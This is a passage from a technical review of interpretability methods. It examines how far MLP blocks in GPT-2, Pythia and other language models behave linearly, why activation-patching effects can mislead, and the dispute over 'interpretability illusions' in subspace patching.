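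A high $R^2$ can mislead too, because it weights each output coordinate by its variance. Suppose a block writes to two coordinates. The first has a variance of 100 and is perfectly linear, while the second has a variance of 1 and a linear map can't predict it at all. The $R^2$ is $100/101$, or about 0.99. If the logit difference between Warsaw and Paris depends only on the second coordinate, the linear map misses the block's entire contribution to it.

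Block 2 of GPT-2 small is an extreme case of this kind. Its overall $R^2$ is 0.996, but the median $R^2$ across individual output entries is 0.16, and a linear map with one output direction achieves at least 90 per cent of the full score. Block 0 of Pythia-160m has a lower overall $R^2$, 0.92, but a linear map fits much more of its output: the median entry scores 0.89, and the map needs 376 directions to reach the same 90 per cent. For patching, the relevant score is the $R^2$ of $w \cdot m$, the part of the output that affects the logit difference under a linear readout. Whipp doesn't report this score, and neither the overall $R^2$ nor the median determines it.

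### What a linear replacement costs

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Peter Balogh replaces a whole MLP block with its best linear map and uses perplexity to measure how much worse the model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A 2 per cent rise in perplexity means the average loss rises by about 0.02.

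In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 costs 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. The extremes for all six models are:

| Model | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | layer 8: +1.6% | layer 23 (last): +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | layer 5: +0.38% | layer 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | layer 5: +8.6% | layer 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | layer 12: +3.1% | layer 6: +28.6% |
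| Pythia-1B | layer 6: +7.4% | layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | layer 10: +1.9% | layer 0: +513.2% |

Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models, so the most and least linear layers in those models may be among the ones not tested. Linearizing the first layer severely degrades Pythia-2.8B but degrades GPT-2 Large by only 1.77 per cent. Balogh suggests that Pythia's blocks are less linear because they run in parallel with attention. This is plausible but untested, and the difference could also come from how the two families encode word positions.

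The small increases in perplexity come from replacing one block at a time. When Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 17.9 per cent before any retraining, although replacing any one of those layers alone raises it by at most 2.5 per cent. The two figures come from different samples of text, so the comparison is rough. Replacing twelve layers at once raised perplexity by 246 per cent.

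Balogh also claims that the nonlinear blocks at layers 10 to 13 were "actively harmful", because the model with linear replacements did better than the original after fine-tuning. The control experiment contradicts this. Fine-tuning improved the model with four linear layers by up to 13.5 per cent, but it improved the unmodified model by 14.8 per cent. Only a version that mixes the linear and nonlinear paths did better than the control, improving by 17.3 per cent.

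### Why the two measurements disagree

The middle blocks of GPT-2 small look strongly nonlinear in Whipp's results, whereas the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium look almost linear in Balogh's. The models differ, but $R^2$ and perplexity would often disagree even on the same block, because $R^2$ compares the error with the variation in the block's own output, while perplexity changes only when the error changes the prediction. If a block contributes little to the prediction, any replacement will barely affect perplexity, however nonlinear the block is. The obvious control is to replace the output with its average. If the average raises perplexity by 3 per cent and the linear map raises it by 2 per cent, the linear map recovers only a third of what the block contributes. Neither Whipp nor Balogh reports this control.

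Whipp also inserted the linear maps into the models and found that $R^2$ can be a poor guide to how much perplexity rises. The linear map for block 0 of llama-160m has an $R^2$ of 0.96, yet replacing the block with it raises perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. Adding a small term that multiplies pairs of inputs improves the $R^2$ by only 0.002 but reduces the increase in perplexity from 76 points to 43. The linear maps for two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B have an $R^2$ of only 0.04 to 0.07, but replacing either block raises perplexity by just 3 to 5 points from a base of 19.8.

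Balogh and Whipp both measured Pythia-160m. For layer 2, Balogh's perplexity increase of 117.9 per cent is about 53 points at the paper's base perplexity of 45.1, close to Whipp's 56. For layer 0, Balogh's 16.9 per cent is about 8 points, while Whipp finds 52. The fits use different text samples and sequence lengths, but it isn't clear why this should affect layer 0 so much more than layer 2. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a single published perplexity increase for a block is weak evidence about that block.

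### Linear on average and linear on a given prompt

A 2 per cent rise in perplexity, or 0.02 in average loss, can come mostly from a few tokens. The average rises by this much if the linear map is perfect on 49 tokens out of 50 and adds 1 to the loss on the other, which divides the probability of the right token by 2.7. The measured increases are skewed in this way. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in loss is 0.003, but for one token in twenty it is at least 0.45, which cuts the probability of the right token by more than a third.

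Balogh looked for a rule to identify which tokens need the nonlinear block. At layer 12, the linear map did worse than the real block by more than 0.05 on average for 221 tokens, each occurring at least ten times. Of these tokens, 149 appeared again in other Wikipedia articles, but only 31.5 per cent of those 149 still exceeded the threshold, and the linear map did better than the real block for 26.8 per cent. In fiction, 22 per cent still exceeded the threshold. Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on the context, not the token.

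The lists clearly fail to transfer, although some of the drop would occur anyway, because tokens selected for high scores will tend to include those that scored high by chance. Classifiers were also trained to predict where the linear map is good enough. At the last layer, the contextual part of the block's input predicted this better than the token's embedding did, but neither predicted it well. The classifiers scored 0.605 with only the contextual part, 0.567 with only the embedding, and 0.609 with both, where 0.5 is chance.

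A block's average linearity over Wikipedia text can't establish that the block is linear on a particular patching prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is", because that prompt may be among the small minority of inputs on which the nonlinearity matters.

### Larger models and other tests

There is little evidence from larger models. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, replaced the GELU function in Falcon-7B's MLP blocks with a fitted straight line. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 75 per cent to zero. This intervention is much harsher than Balogh's, because it appears to change all the blocks at once and because it fits the nonlinear function instead of the whole block. A least-squares fit to the whole block is always at least as good on the data used for fitting,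 because replacing GELU with a line turns the block into one of the linear maps that least squares can choose.

The TinyLlama scores are also hard to interpret. In one of the two blocks, the median output entry has an $R^2$ of −0.21. With enough data, the best linear map can't do worse than predicting the average, since it could always do that itself. A negative score therefore means the map has overfitted or the held-out text differs from the text used for fitting. Some of TinyLlama's apparent nonlinearity probably comes from fitting a matrix with 2,048 inputs to too few tokens. Whipp treats the result as only directional.

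An older paper, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), fitted linear maps to the MLP blocks of BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. The maps left 30 to 60 per cent of the variance unexplained, which falls between the extremes.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, get a much higher figure by asking a narrower question. They train sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a small number of active features, on both the inputs and the outputs of MLP blocks in Pythia models. They reduce one input feature by 1 (its typical value is 2.5) and check whether the slope at the starting point predicts the change in one output feature. In one layer of Pythia-410m, the slope predicts the change almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of feature pairs.

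This doesn't show that the block is close to one fixed matrix, because the slope can differ from one token to the next. The training also pushes most slopes towards zero, and two unconnected features pass the test easily. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the block look more linear than ordinary sparse autoencoders do. Swapping Poland for France also changes many features at once, something this test never does.

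### Patching in the linear prediction

A patching experiment could test linearity on exactly the prompts that matter. Neither Whipp nor Balogh ran one, so what follows is a proposal. Write the block's output as a linear part plus a remainder $\rho$:

$$m = A\,N(r) + b + \rho(r)$$

Under a linear readout, the effect of an ordinary patch then has two parts:

$$w \cdot \Delta m = w \cdot A\,\Delta N(r) + w \cdot \Delta\rho$$

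The experiment would measure them separately:

1. Fit $A$ and $b$ by exact least squares on ordinary text that does not contain the test prompts.
2. Patch the true clean output into the corrupted run and record the change in the logit difference.
3. Repeat the patch with $m_{\text{corrupted}} + A\,\Delta N(r)$, which changes only the linear part.
4. Repeat it with $m_{\text{corrupted}} + \Delta\rho$, which changes only the remainder.

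Adding the predicted difference to the corrupted output preserves the remainder that the two prompts share. Patching in the full prediction, $A\,N(r_{\text{clean}}) + b$, would be simpler, but it would delete that remainder, and the deletion alone could damage the model.

Suppose the true patch raises the logit difference by 3 points, while the linear part alone raises it by 2.4 and the remainder by 0.6. Four fifths of the effect then comes from applying a fixed transform to a difference already in the block's input. Patching the stream before the block would count that difference again, as happens whenever modules act in series. If the linear part raises the logit difference by only 0.3, the block's nonlinearity is essential to how it treats these two prompts.

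A successful linear prediction would not rule out lookup, because a matrix can also store associations between countries and capitals. A matrix fitted on ordinary text is less likely to predict the outputs by accident than one fitted on the test prompts. GPT-2 Medium's residual stream has 1,024 entries, more than the 248 countries and territories in Merullo and colleagues' test, so a matrix could fit the outputs for all of them almost perfectly, whatever the block does. Anyone who fits on capital-city prompts therefore has to test on countries left out of the fit.

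That model is a good place to start because we have both the capitals transplant and Balogh's measurements for it. Neither Whipp nor Balogh covers GPT-2 XL, so the blocks in the Space Needle experiments remain unmeasured.

If the effects from steps 3 and 4 do not add up to the effect from step 2, the readout is nonlinear. This can happen even when linearising the blocks themselves does little damage to the model. GPT-2 Large is the most linear model in Balogh's survey, and linearising any one layer degrades it by at most 3.7 per cent. But in *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate patch effects linearly, fails for this model's MLP outputs. On indirect object identification, its estimates have a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects. Their method, which replaces the gradients with coefficients from different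 propagation rules, reaches 0.956.

### When linearity comes from small updates

A whole layer can look linear because it barely changes the stream. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted linear maps from the stream after one layer to the stream after the next. They report a score of 0.99 on a scale like $R^2$, and scores close to 1 for every model they tested, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama models.

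The residual connection can produce such a score by itself. Suppose a layer adds an update a tenth as long as the stream, and no linear map can predict that update. Copying the stream unchanged then leaves only the update unexplained, which is $0.01/1.01$ of the total squared length, so the layer scores 0.99 even though everything it computes is nonlinear. Razzhigaev and colleagues recognise this, and find that layers add little relative to the length of the stream and that the score drops considerably when they fit the update alone.

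They also trained small models with a penalty that pushes the streams after consecutive layers to point in similar directions. This made the layers less linear, so smaller updates do not imply a more linear computation. They suggest the models compensated for the smaller changes with more nonlinear processing, but they did not test this.

Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, report near-perfect linearity scores for two models that process both images and text. The text result is close to guaranteed, because they fit and score the linear map on the same 1,563 tokens, and a matrix with 4,096 inputs can fit 1,563 points almost exactly. The 21,964 image tokens are a better test, but they come from only 16 examples.

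Compression methods rely on the same small updates. Razzhigaev and colleagues remove the most linear layers with little loss in performance, and *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces several layers with one linear transformation. *ReplaceMe* first selects layers whose removal barely affects performance, so its success is weak evidence about the blocks that patching identifies as important.

A linear block can have a large patch effect if its matrix strongly amplifies the difference between the prompts, but a block that makes small updates will usually have a small effect, whether or not it is linear. For example, in the linear chain whose blocks each add a tenth of what they receive, each patch recovers only about 9 per cent of the gap. Small updates could explain why Meng and colleagues found negligible effects when they restored single MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL.

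A small update can still have a large effect, because the effect depends on the update's component along $w$ rather than its overall length. If the incoming difference is perpendicular to $w$ and the output difference is not, the update accounts for the entire gap at that position.

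## Patches that restore most of the residual stream

When an MLP block makes a very large update, patching its output can restore almost the whole residual stream at that position. The patch leaves only the incoming difference $\Delta r$ uncorrected, and this may be small compared with the difference in the MLP output, $\Delta m$. If it is, later modules receive nearly clean input from that position and behave much as they do in the clean run. The effect is real but gives little information about the task, because the same patch would restore almost anything else the model computes from that position.

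We can measure how close a patch comes to replacing the stream:

$$\text{distance closed} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \Delta r \rVert}{\lVert \Delta r + \Delta m \rVert}$$

The length (norm) of the MLP output doesn't determine this. Suppose the stream entering the block is $(3,1)$ in the clean run and $(-3,1)$ in the corrupted run. The two blocks below both produce outputs about 16 times as long as that stream:

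| Block | Clean output | Corrupted output | Distance before patch | Distance after patch | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | $(30,40)$ | $(-30,40)$ | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| Constant | $(0,50)$ | $(0,50)$ | 6 | 6 | 0% |

The amplifying block multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and writes 40 to the second. Patching its output restores nearly the whole residual stream, even though the runs differ only because of an earlier module. Patching the constant block's output has no effect.

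A very large entry in the MLP output matters to the patch only if it differs between the two runs. If a block writes 1,000 to one coordinate in both runs, that entry makes up nearly all of the output's length but cancels out of $\Delta m$. If the block writes it only in the clean run, the entry dominates $\Delta m$, and the patch restores it along with everything that depends on it, including how much normalisation shrinks the other coordinates.

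### The last MLP block of an image encoder

In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with three models that answer questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B. In each model, a vision encoder with its own attention and MLP blocks turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes together with the text. They damaged the images in 15 ways, such as by adding noise, blur or fog. This lowered accuracy on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes by 8 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

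The clean run uses the original image and the corrupted run uses the damaged one. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP block in the vision encoder with its clean output, at every position in the image, and measured the answer margin:

$$M = z_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean}(z_{\text{incorrect}})$$

The patch effect is the share of the lost margin that returns, averaged over 100 images for each kind of damage.

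Restoring the MLP output in the last encoder block of Ovis2-4B appears to recover almost the entire gap. No other attention or MLP output in any of the three models recovers more than about half. In InternVL3-2B, the recovery is spread over the middle blocks, with each contributing a little, and restoring some early outputs alone makes the answers worse for blur and similar damage.

Piórczyński and colleagues do not credit the Ovis2 MLP block with the recovery, because its output accounts for most of the norm of the stream leaving that layer. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so restoring the encoder's whole stream after any layer must recover 100 per cent of the margin, and they confirmed that it does in every run. If the last MLP output makes up most of that stream, patching it is close to restoring the whole stream, which is guaranteed to recover the full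 margin.

This is a sensible reason for caution, but the norm share alone doesn't show how much of the residual stream the patch restores. Much of the MLP output could be the same for clean and damaged images, as in the constant block above. If the patch closed only a small part of the distance between the clean and damaged residual streams and still recovered nearly the whole margin, much of the recovery should be credited to the block. Piórczyński and colleagues report the norm share but not the distance closed.

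Their other experiments make the stream explanation more likely. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they moved the encoder's activations gradually from their noisy to their clean values, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion. They also restored random parts of the last encoder block's output, and needed about 60 per cent of its coordinates to recover half the gap. No small part of the stream seems to carry most of the damage in that model, so a patch that recovers nearly the whole gap has probably restored most of the stream. Restoring a small part recovers more of the gap in Ovis2, so the argument is weaker for that model.

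A correction to a block can recover more than patching in the block's clean output does. Replacing the output with $m_{\text{clean}} + \Delta r$ would make the whole stream clean and recover 100 per cent at any block, however small the block's usual contribution. This contradicts Piórczyński and colleagues' further claim that the clean output is the best possible correction, so that its patch effect is an upper limit on what any correction to that block could achieve. ROME relies on the freedom to choose an output other than the clean one when it searches for a vector that changes a fact.

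### The first MLP block as a second embedding

Patching the first MLP block's output can have a large effect because, after the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains only that output, the token's starting vector and one attention output. If later layers depend mainly on the MLP output for the token's identity, restoring that output at a changed token mostly restores the original token's identity.

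The best direct evidence comes from *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small. The paper subtracts each token's original embedding from the residual stream immediately after the first MLP block has added its output. Average loss on 3,000 documents falls slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the rest of the model can work without the original embedding. The paper calls the first MLP block's output, computed from the token alone, the "effective embedding".

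In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda suggests that GPT-2 small needs this second embedding because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens. The starting vector for "Poland" therefore tends to raise the score of "Poland" as the next word, which is rarely right. The first MLP block can move the token's identity into a different part of the stream, where it doesn't have this effect.

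The effective embedding doesn't capture all the information about a token that later layers use. *Copy Suppression* also takes the input that a head in layer 10 uses to compute its attention to each word, and keeps only the part that lies along the effective embedding. The head's attention to the important words, which averages 0.21, typically falls by 0.09. The deletion test also removes the starting vector, whereas a patch leaves the wrong token's starting vector in the stream, which could do more harm.

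If a researcher patches the first MLP output at "Poland" into the question about the capital of France, most of the logit difference should return. But the same patch should work equally well if the prompts ask about the currency or the official language, because every later computation about the country starts from the same restored token. A 90 per cent recovery on capitals would therefore not mean that the first block stores capitals. The block might instead look up a vector for each word in the vocabulary.

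Experiments on particular tasks fit this account. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which explains indirect object identification in GPT-2 small using 26 attention heads, also knocks out each of the model's MLP blocks in turn. Removing the first block reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the wrong name gets a higher logit than the right one. Removing any other block alone has little effect, and removing all eleven others together harms performance about as much as removing the first. The task depends on recognising a repeated name, so a model that can no longer identify the names in its input will fail regardless of what else the first block contributes to the task.

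*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) finds that two MLP blocks, the first and block 9 (counting from 0), are highly important when GPT-2 small continues sequences such as "1 2 3". The paper tentatively describes the first as a "further embedding". Before block 9, the logit lens usually shows the last number in the prompt, and after it the next number in the sequence. This makes block 9 a much better candidate for the step that turns 3 into 4, which a ranking by importance alone would not show. The paper suggests, however, that several components may share this step.

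The problem also occurs outside GPT-2 small. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches attention and MLP outputs at all 34 positions of a prompt at once, over 160 pairs of prompts that state different goals. Both outputs of the first layer score very high. The paper attributes this to differences in the text and leaves the first layer out of its conclusions about where the model handles time. This explanation is plausible because both outputs come almost directly from the changed words, but excluding the layer doesn't test it.

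This also weakens Choe and colleagues' evidence that early MLP outputs at the last subject token matter for factual recall. When noise has corrupted the subject, an early MLP output from the clean run would help restore the subject's name even if no fact were stored nearby. Patching from layer 1 upwards would reduce the problem, but the next few blocks may also help identify the word. Replacing the first block of Pythia-2.8B with a linear map greatly impairs the model, but this result is equally ambiguous, because damage to the representation of every token would harm every task.

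### Separating the block from the stream

For every large patch effect, researchers can check for this problem by reporting the MLP output's share of the norm, $\lVert m \rVert / (\lVert m \rVert + \lVert r \rVert)$, and the distance closed. If a patch closes 90 per cent of the distance and recovers 90 per cent of the gap, it shows that the position matters, but we already expected that if the position holds the word that changed. A patch that closes 5 per cent of the distance and recovers 60 per cent of the gap is much better evidence about the block, because a small part of the difference accounts for most of the effect.

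The ten-layer window in GPT-2 XL needs the same check. One MLP output may be a small part of the stream, but patching ten together could remove much of the difference between the clean and noisy streams. If the patch removed 35 per cent of that difference, recovering 35 per cent of the gap would be unremarkable.

Patching the whole stream just after the block shows how much of the gap a patch at that position can recover. If the stream patch recovers 40 per cent and the MLP patch recovers 39 per cent, the MLP patch has almost the same effect as a clean stream at that position.

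It is tempting to compare this with a patch to the stream just before the MLP block, but in most models the two give identical results. With a clean input, the block produces its clean output, so the stream after it is clean too. A useful comparison has to freeze the MLP output at its corrupted value, as in Meng and colleagues' severing test:

| Patch | Stream after the block | Recovery in the amplifying example |
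|---|---|---|
| MLP output | $r_{\text{corrupted}} + m_{\text{clean}}$ | 91% |
| Incoming stream, MLP frozen | $r_{\text{clean}} + m_{\text{corrupted}}$ | 9% |
| Incoming stream, MLP free to respond | $r_{\text{clean}} + m_{\text{clean}}$ | 100% |
| Whole stream after the block | $r_{\text{clean}} + m_{\text{clean}}$ | 100% |

When the score is the first coordinate, the recoveries show that most of the difference passes through the MLP output, but the block in this example only multiplies its input by ten. To find out whether a block contributes something specific to capitals, the researcher also has to ask the model other questions about the country. If patching the block's output at "Poland" restores the capital but leaves the answers about currency and language unchanged, restoring the word alone can't explain the result.

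Attribution patching takes little compute and can flag outputs that need these checks. In GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, Nanda found that the method's linear estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP output, but good for the outputs of all the other attention and MLP blocks. He argues that the approximation works best for changes that are small compared with the rest of the stream. A poor estimate is therefore a reason to check the distance closed, though it doesn't prove that the patch has replaced the stream, since later layers can be strongly nonlinear for other reasons.

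### Recovery above 100 per cent

A programming error can also make a patch restore too much. In Marín (2026), *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, the clean run uses a question followed by a correct one-word answer, and the corrupted run uses the same question followed by an incorrect one. The patch replaces the stream entering one layer of the corrupted run with the stream from the clean run, and the score is the share of the correct token's logit that the patch restores.

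In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery averaged about 100 per cent at every depth, including the first layer, and reached 138 per cent on one group of questions. Marín attributes this to the code that matches saved states to layers. StableLM-2 uses a different name for its layers than the Llama and Mistral models do, so the code inserted a nearly final state at every layer. Such a state already contains most of the answer, so recovery is high whichever layer receives it. Marín excludes the model from the conclusions and has not yet re-run it with corrected code, so the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

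Uniform recovery at or above 100 per cent is a good reason to check the code, but it doesn't prove an error. A block's share can exceed 100 per cent when the rest of the model offsets part of its effect, and replacing the residual stream at every changed token before the first layer always recovers exactly 100 per cent. Marín therefore goes too far in arguing that recovery can't legitimately exceed 100 per cent and that a valid patch at the first layer can't restore the answer.

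The protocol as Marín describes it should give exactly 100 per cent recovery at every layer. The two runs differ only in their last token, and earlier positions can't attend to it, so only the last position's stream differs. StableLM-2 fails this test despite its average, because its scores have standard deviations of 74 to 89 percentage points across questions. LLaMA-2 13B fails more clearly, with an average recovery of about zero. Marín interprets that zero as evidence that no single layer determines the answer, but it may be another fault in the experiment. The sample answers in the paper are whole sentences, and if Marín used those, the runs would differ at many positions and patching the last one would no longer guarantee full recovery.

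Patches with a known result test the code better than a general limit of 100 per cent on recovery. *Refit the Probe* (2026) replaces the whole output of a model's final block at the position where the model gives its answer, and reports a recovery of 1.000 in each of four training runs. The equivalent test for Marín's experiment is to patch the last position before the first layer and require full recovery on every question, because large errors in opposite directions can average out to nearly 100 per cent.

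## When part of an MLP activation has an effect and the whole has none

Researchers can also patch only part of an activation. A model may store a feature, such as the order of two names, along a direction that spans many neurons. Patching only that direction should then change the feature and nothing else. But such a patch can have a large effect even in an MLP block that contributes almost nothing to the task.

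Let $h$ be the block's hidden activation, the long vector that $W_{\text{out}}$ turns into the MLP output. Patching along a unit vector $v$ replaces only the component of $h$ that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{dest}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{dest}}\big)\, v$$

Patching all of $h$ has the same effect as patching the MLP output, because $W_{\text{out}}$ and the offset are the same in both runs.

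### One direction in layer 8 of GPT-2 small

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. One prompt is "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the other starts with "John and Mary" instead. The right answer is "Mary" in both. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last position that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to find the other name. Patching in the opposite signal should therefore make the model answer "John".

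The MLP block in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but earlier work found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues searched the block's hidden activation at the last position with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction that best produces the intended change when patched. They tested the direction on names, objects and sentence templates not used in training.

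Both prompts have the same answer, so the usual measure of an effect, as a share of the gap between two runs, doesn't apply. The effect here is the fall in the logit difference between Mary and John, as a share of its unpatched value. At 100 per cent the two names have equal logits, and above that John's is higher.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
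|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ passes on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that $W_{\text{out}}$ cancels | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the activation along one direction out of 3,072 removes almost half of the model's preference for the name "Mary", but replacing the whole activation slightly increases that preference.

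### How the direction gets its effect

The output matrix maps the hidden activation's 3,072 entries to 768, so it must send at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. These dimensions form the matrix's null space. The activation's component in the null space can differ between prompts, but those differences never reach the rest of the model.

Two coordinates are enough to show what happens. Suppose the output matrix ignores the first coordinate and passes on the second. The hidden activation is $(1,0)$ in the source run and $(-1,0)$ in the destination run, so the block outputs 0 in both. The patch along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ works as follows:

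1. The source has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ and the destination has $-1/\sqrt{2}$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$.
2. The patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1,1)$ to the destination.
3. The patched activation is $(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$.
4. The output matrix passes on the second coordinate, so the block outputs 1, a value that neither run had.

The first coordinate supplies the difference between the prompts and the second supplies the effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant, because it could change the output but hardly varies in normal runs. Patching either one alone does nothing:

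| Patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| First coordinate | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| Second coordinate | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
| Along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| Along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0,-1)$ | −1 |

Every step here is linear, so a linear block and a linear readout give no protection. If $q$ is the vector that converts changes in $h$ into changes in the logit difference, patching the whole activation has an effect of $q \cdot \Delta h$, as in the linear patch formula. Patching along $v$ has an effect of $(q \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta h)$, which can be large even when $q \cdot \Delta h$ is zero. The best choice of $v$ gives

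$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert \Delta h \rVert + q \cdot \Delta h\big)$$

An optimiser can therefore find a direction with a large effect whenever both vectors are long, whether or not they point in similar directions. For a single pair of prompts and two random vectors with 3,072 entries, the best direction typically has about 28 times the effect of the whole patch. One direction can work for many pairs only if the activations within each pair differ in a way that is consistent across pairs, which name order makes possible.

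The direction in GPT-2 small fits this account well. Its cancelled part has length 0.65 and its other part 0.75, close to the equal mixture that is optimal when $q \cdot \Delta h$ is zero. The cancelled part also separates the two name orders much more clearly than the other part does. Before the patch, the MLP output differs only slightly between the two orders along the direction that the later heads use, and the patch makes this difference large and reverses its sign.

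Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP block with random weights. They added the change in the random block's output to the real block's output, and found a direction with a larger effect than the original direction. This is their best evidence, because a direction that can be found with random weights can't show what the real block learned in training.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

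In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how the network represents information. Their experiments agree with those of Makelov and colleagues on the main measurements. Patching along a direction in the residual stream changes the answer as intended in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for a direction in the MLP activation.

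They read the 4 per cent as a failure to find any structure. They also object to measuring logit differences, because a drop in the probability of Mary from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit difference by about 50 per cent without changing any answer. The effect here was much larger. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the task is about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7 per cent is roughly 1.5 points and cuts the odds of Mary over John by a factor of nearly five. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share the position signal, so one module can matter without changing the answer by itself.

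Wu and colleagues' main technical argument concerns a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal, so $(0,0,1)$ should pass any test for a genuine direction. But the part of it that the output weights pass on is only $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction the network uses.

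This result depends on leaving the vector at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction with a unit vector, and rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to unit length gives an output of 5, the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss worse, but it removes the loss. The rescaled test is still no better at telling the directions apart. It also gives 5 for $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction that works through the dormant second unit, because this network has only one output dimension. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails on the toy network, though for a different reason. The toy network is also a poor model of layer 8, because patching the toy network's whole hidden activation has the full effect.

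They also argue that these patches stay within the set of activations that real inputs produce. This is true of a patch to the whole activation but not of a patch to one direction. In the two-coordinate example, the second coordinate is 0 in every natural activation but 1 in the patched one.

Makelov and colleagues' paper already considers a more difficult objection. Perhaps layer 8 contains two directions that both carry name order, with effects that normally cancel, and the patch separates them. The last two rows of the two-coordinate table can be described in exactly this way. They accept that they can't rule it out, but consider it unlikely for three reasons:

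- The direction's existence doesn't depend on the trained weights.
- Strong effects that cancel almost exactly should be rare.
- The same argument would find such a pair in nearly every MLP block between two modules that communicate through the residual stream, although known circuits use few of those blocks.

They also concede that the choice of coordinates in the toy network is arbitrary, and that after a rotation the "illusory" direction plays the role of the genuine one. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP activation with the residual stream. Their argument therefore relies on modules being meaningful units of explanation.

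The two sides disagree about whether a causal effect from patching is enough. If it is, the direction in layer 8 is a real finding, and it would be useful to someone who wants to change the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues have the better argument on whether GPT-2 small uses this MLP block to carry name order, because the pathway would also have to be active in normal runs, and it almost never is.

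### Directions that change facts

Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP activation at the last subject token can change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The effect disappears when they patch the whole activation or remove the part of the direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on names, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source prompt's answer. Makelov, Lange and colleagues say in the 2024 conference version that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

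The directions also help explain why ROME, which changes a fact by editing one MLP block, succeeds in layers where tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that changing the activation along a single direction can closely imitate a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the cancelled part of that direction, the score for the new answer fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means complete confidence. An edit can therefore create a pathway through a block even if the block did not store the fact.

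### Patches that leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions other than DAS can have the same problem. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc. They prove that for almost any shape of the natural set, swapping coordinates between natural activations can produce a point outside it. In language models, they found unnatural activations after DAS, after adding the average difference between two classes, and after replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

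An unnatural activation is harmless if the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, and they stress that the harm depends on the claim a researcher makes. In one example, adding the average difference between two classes gives the intended answer only because it activates a neuron that is inactive on every natural input.

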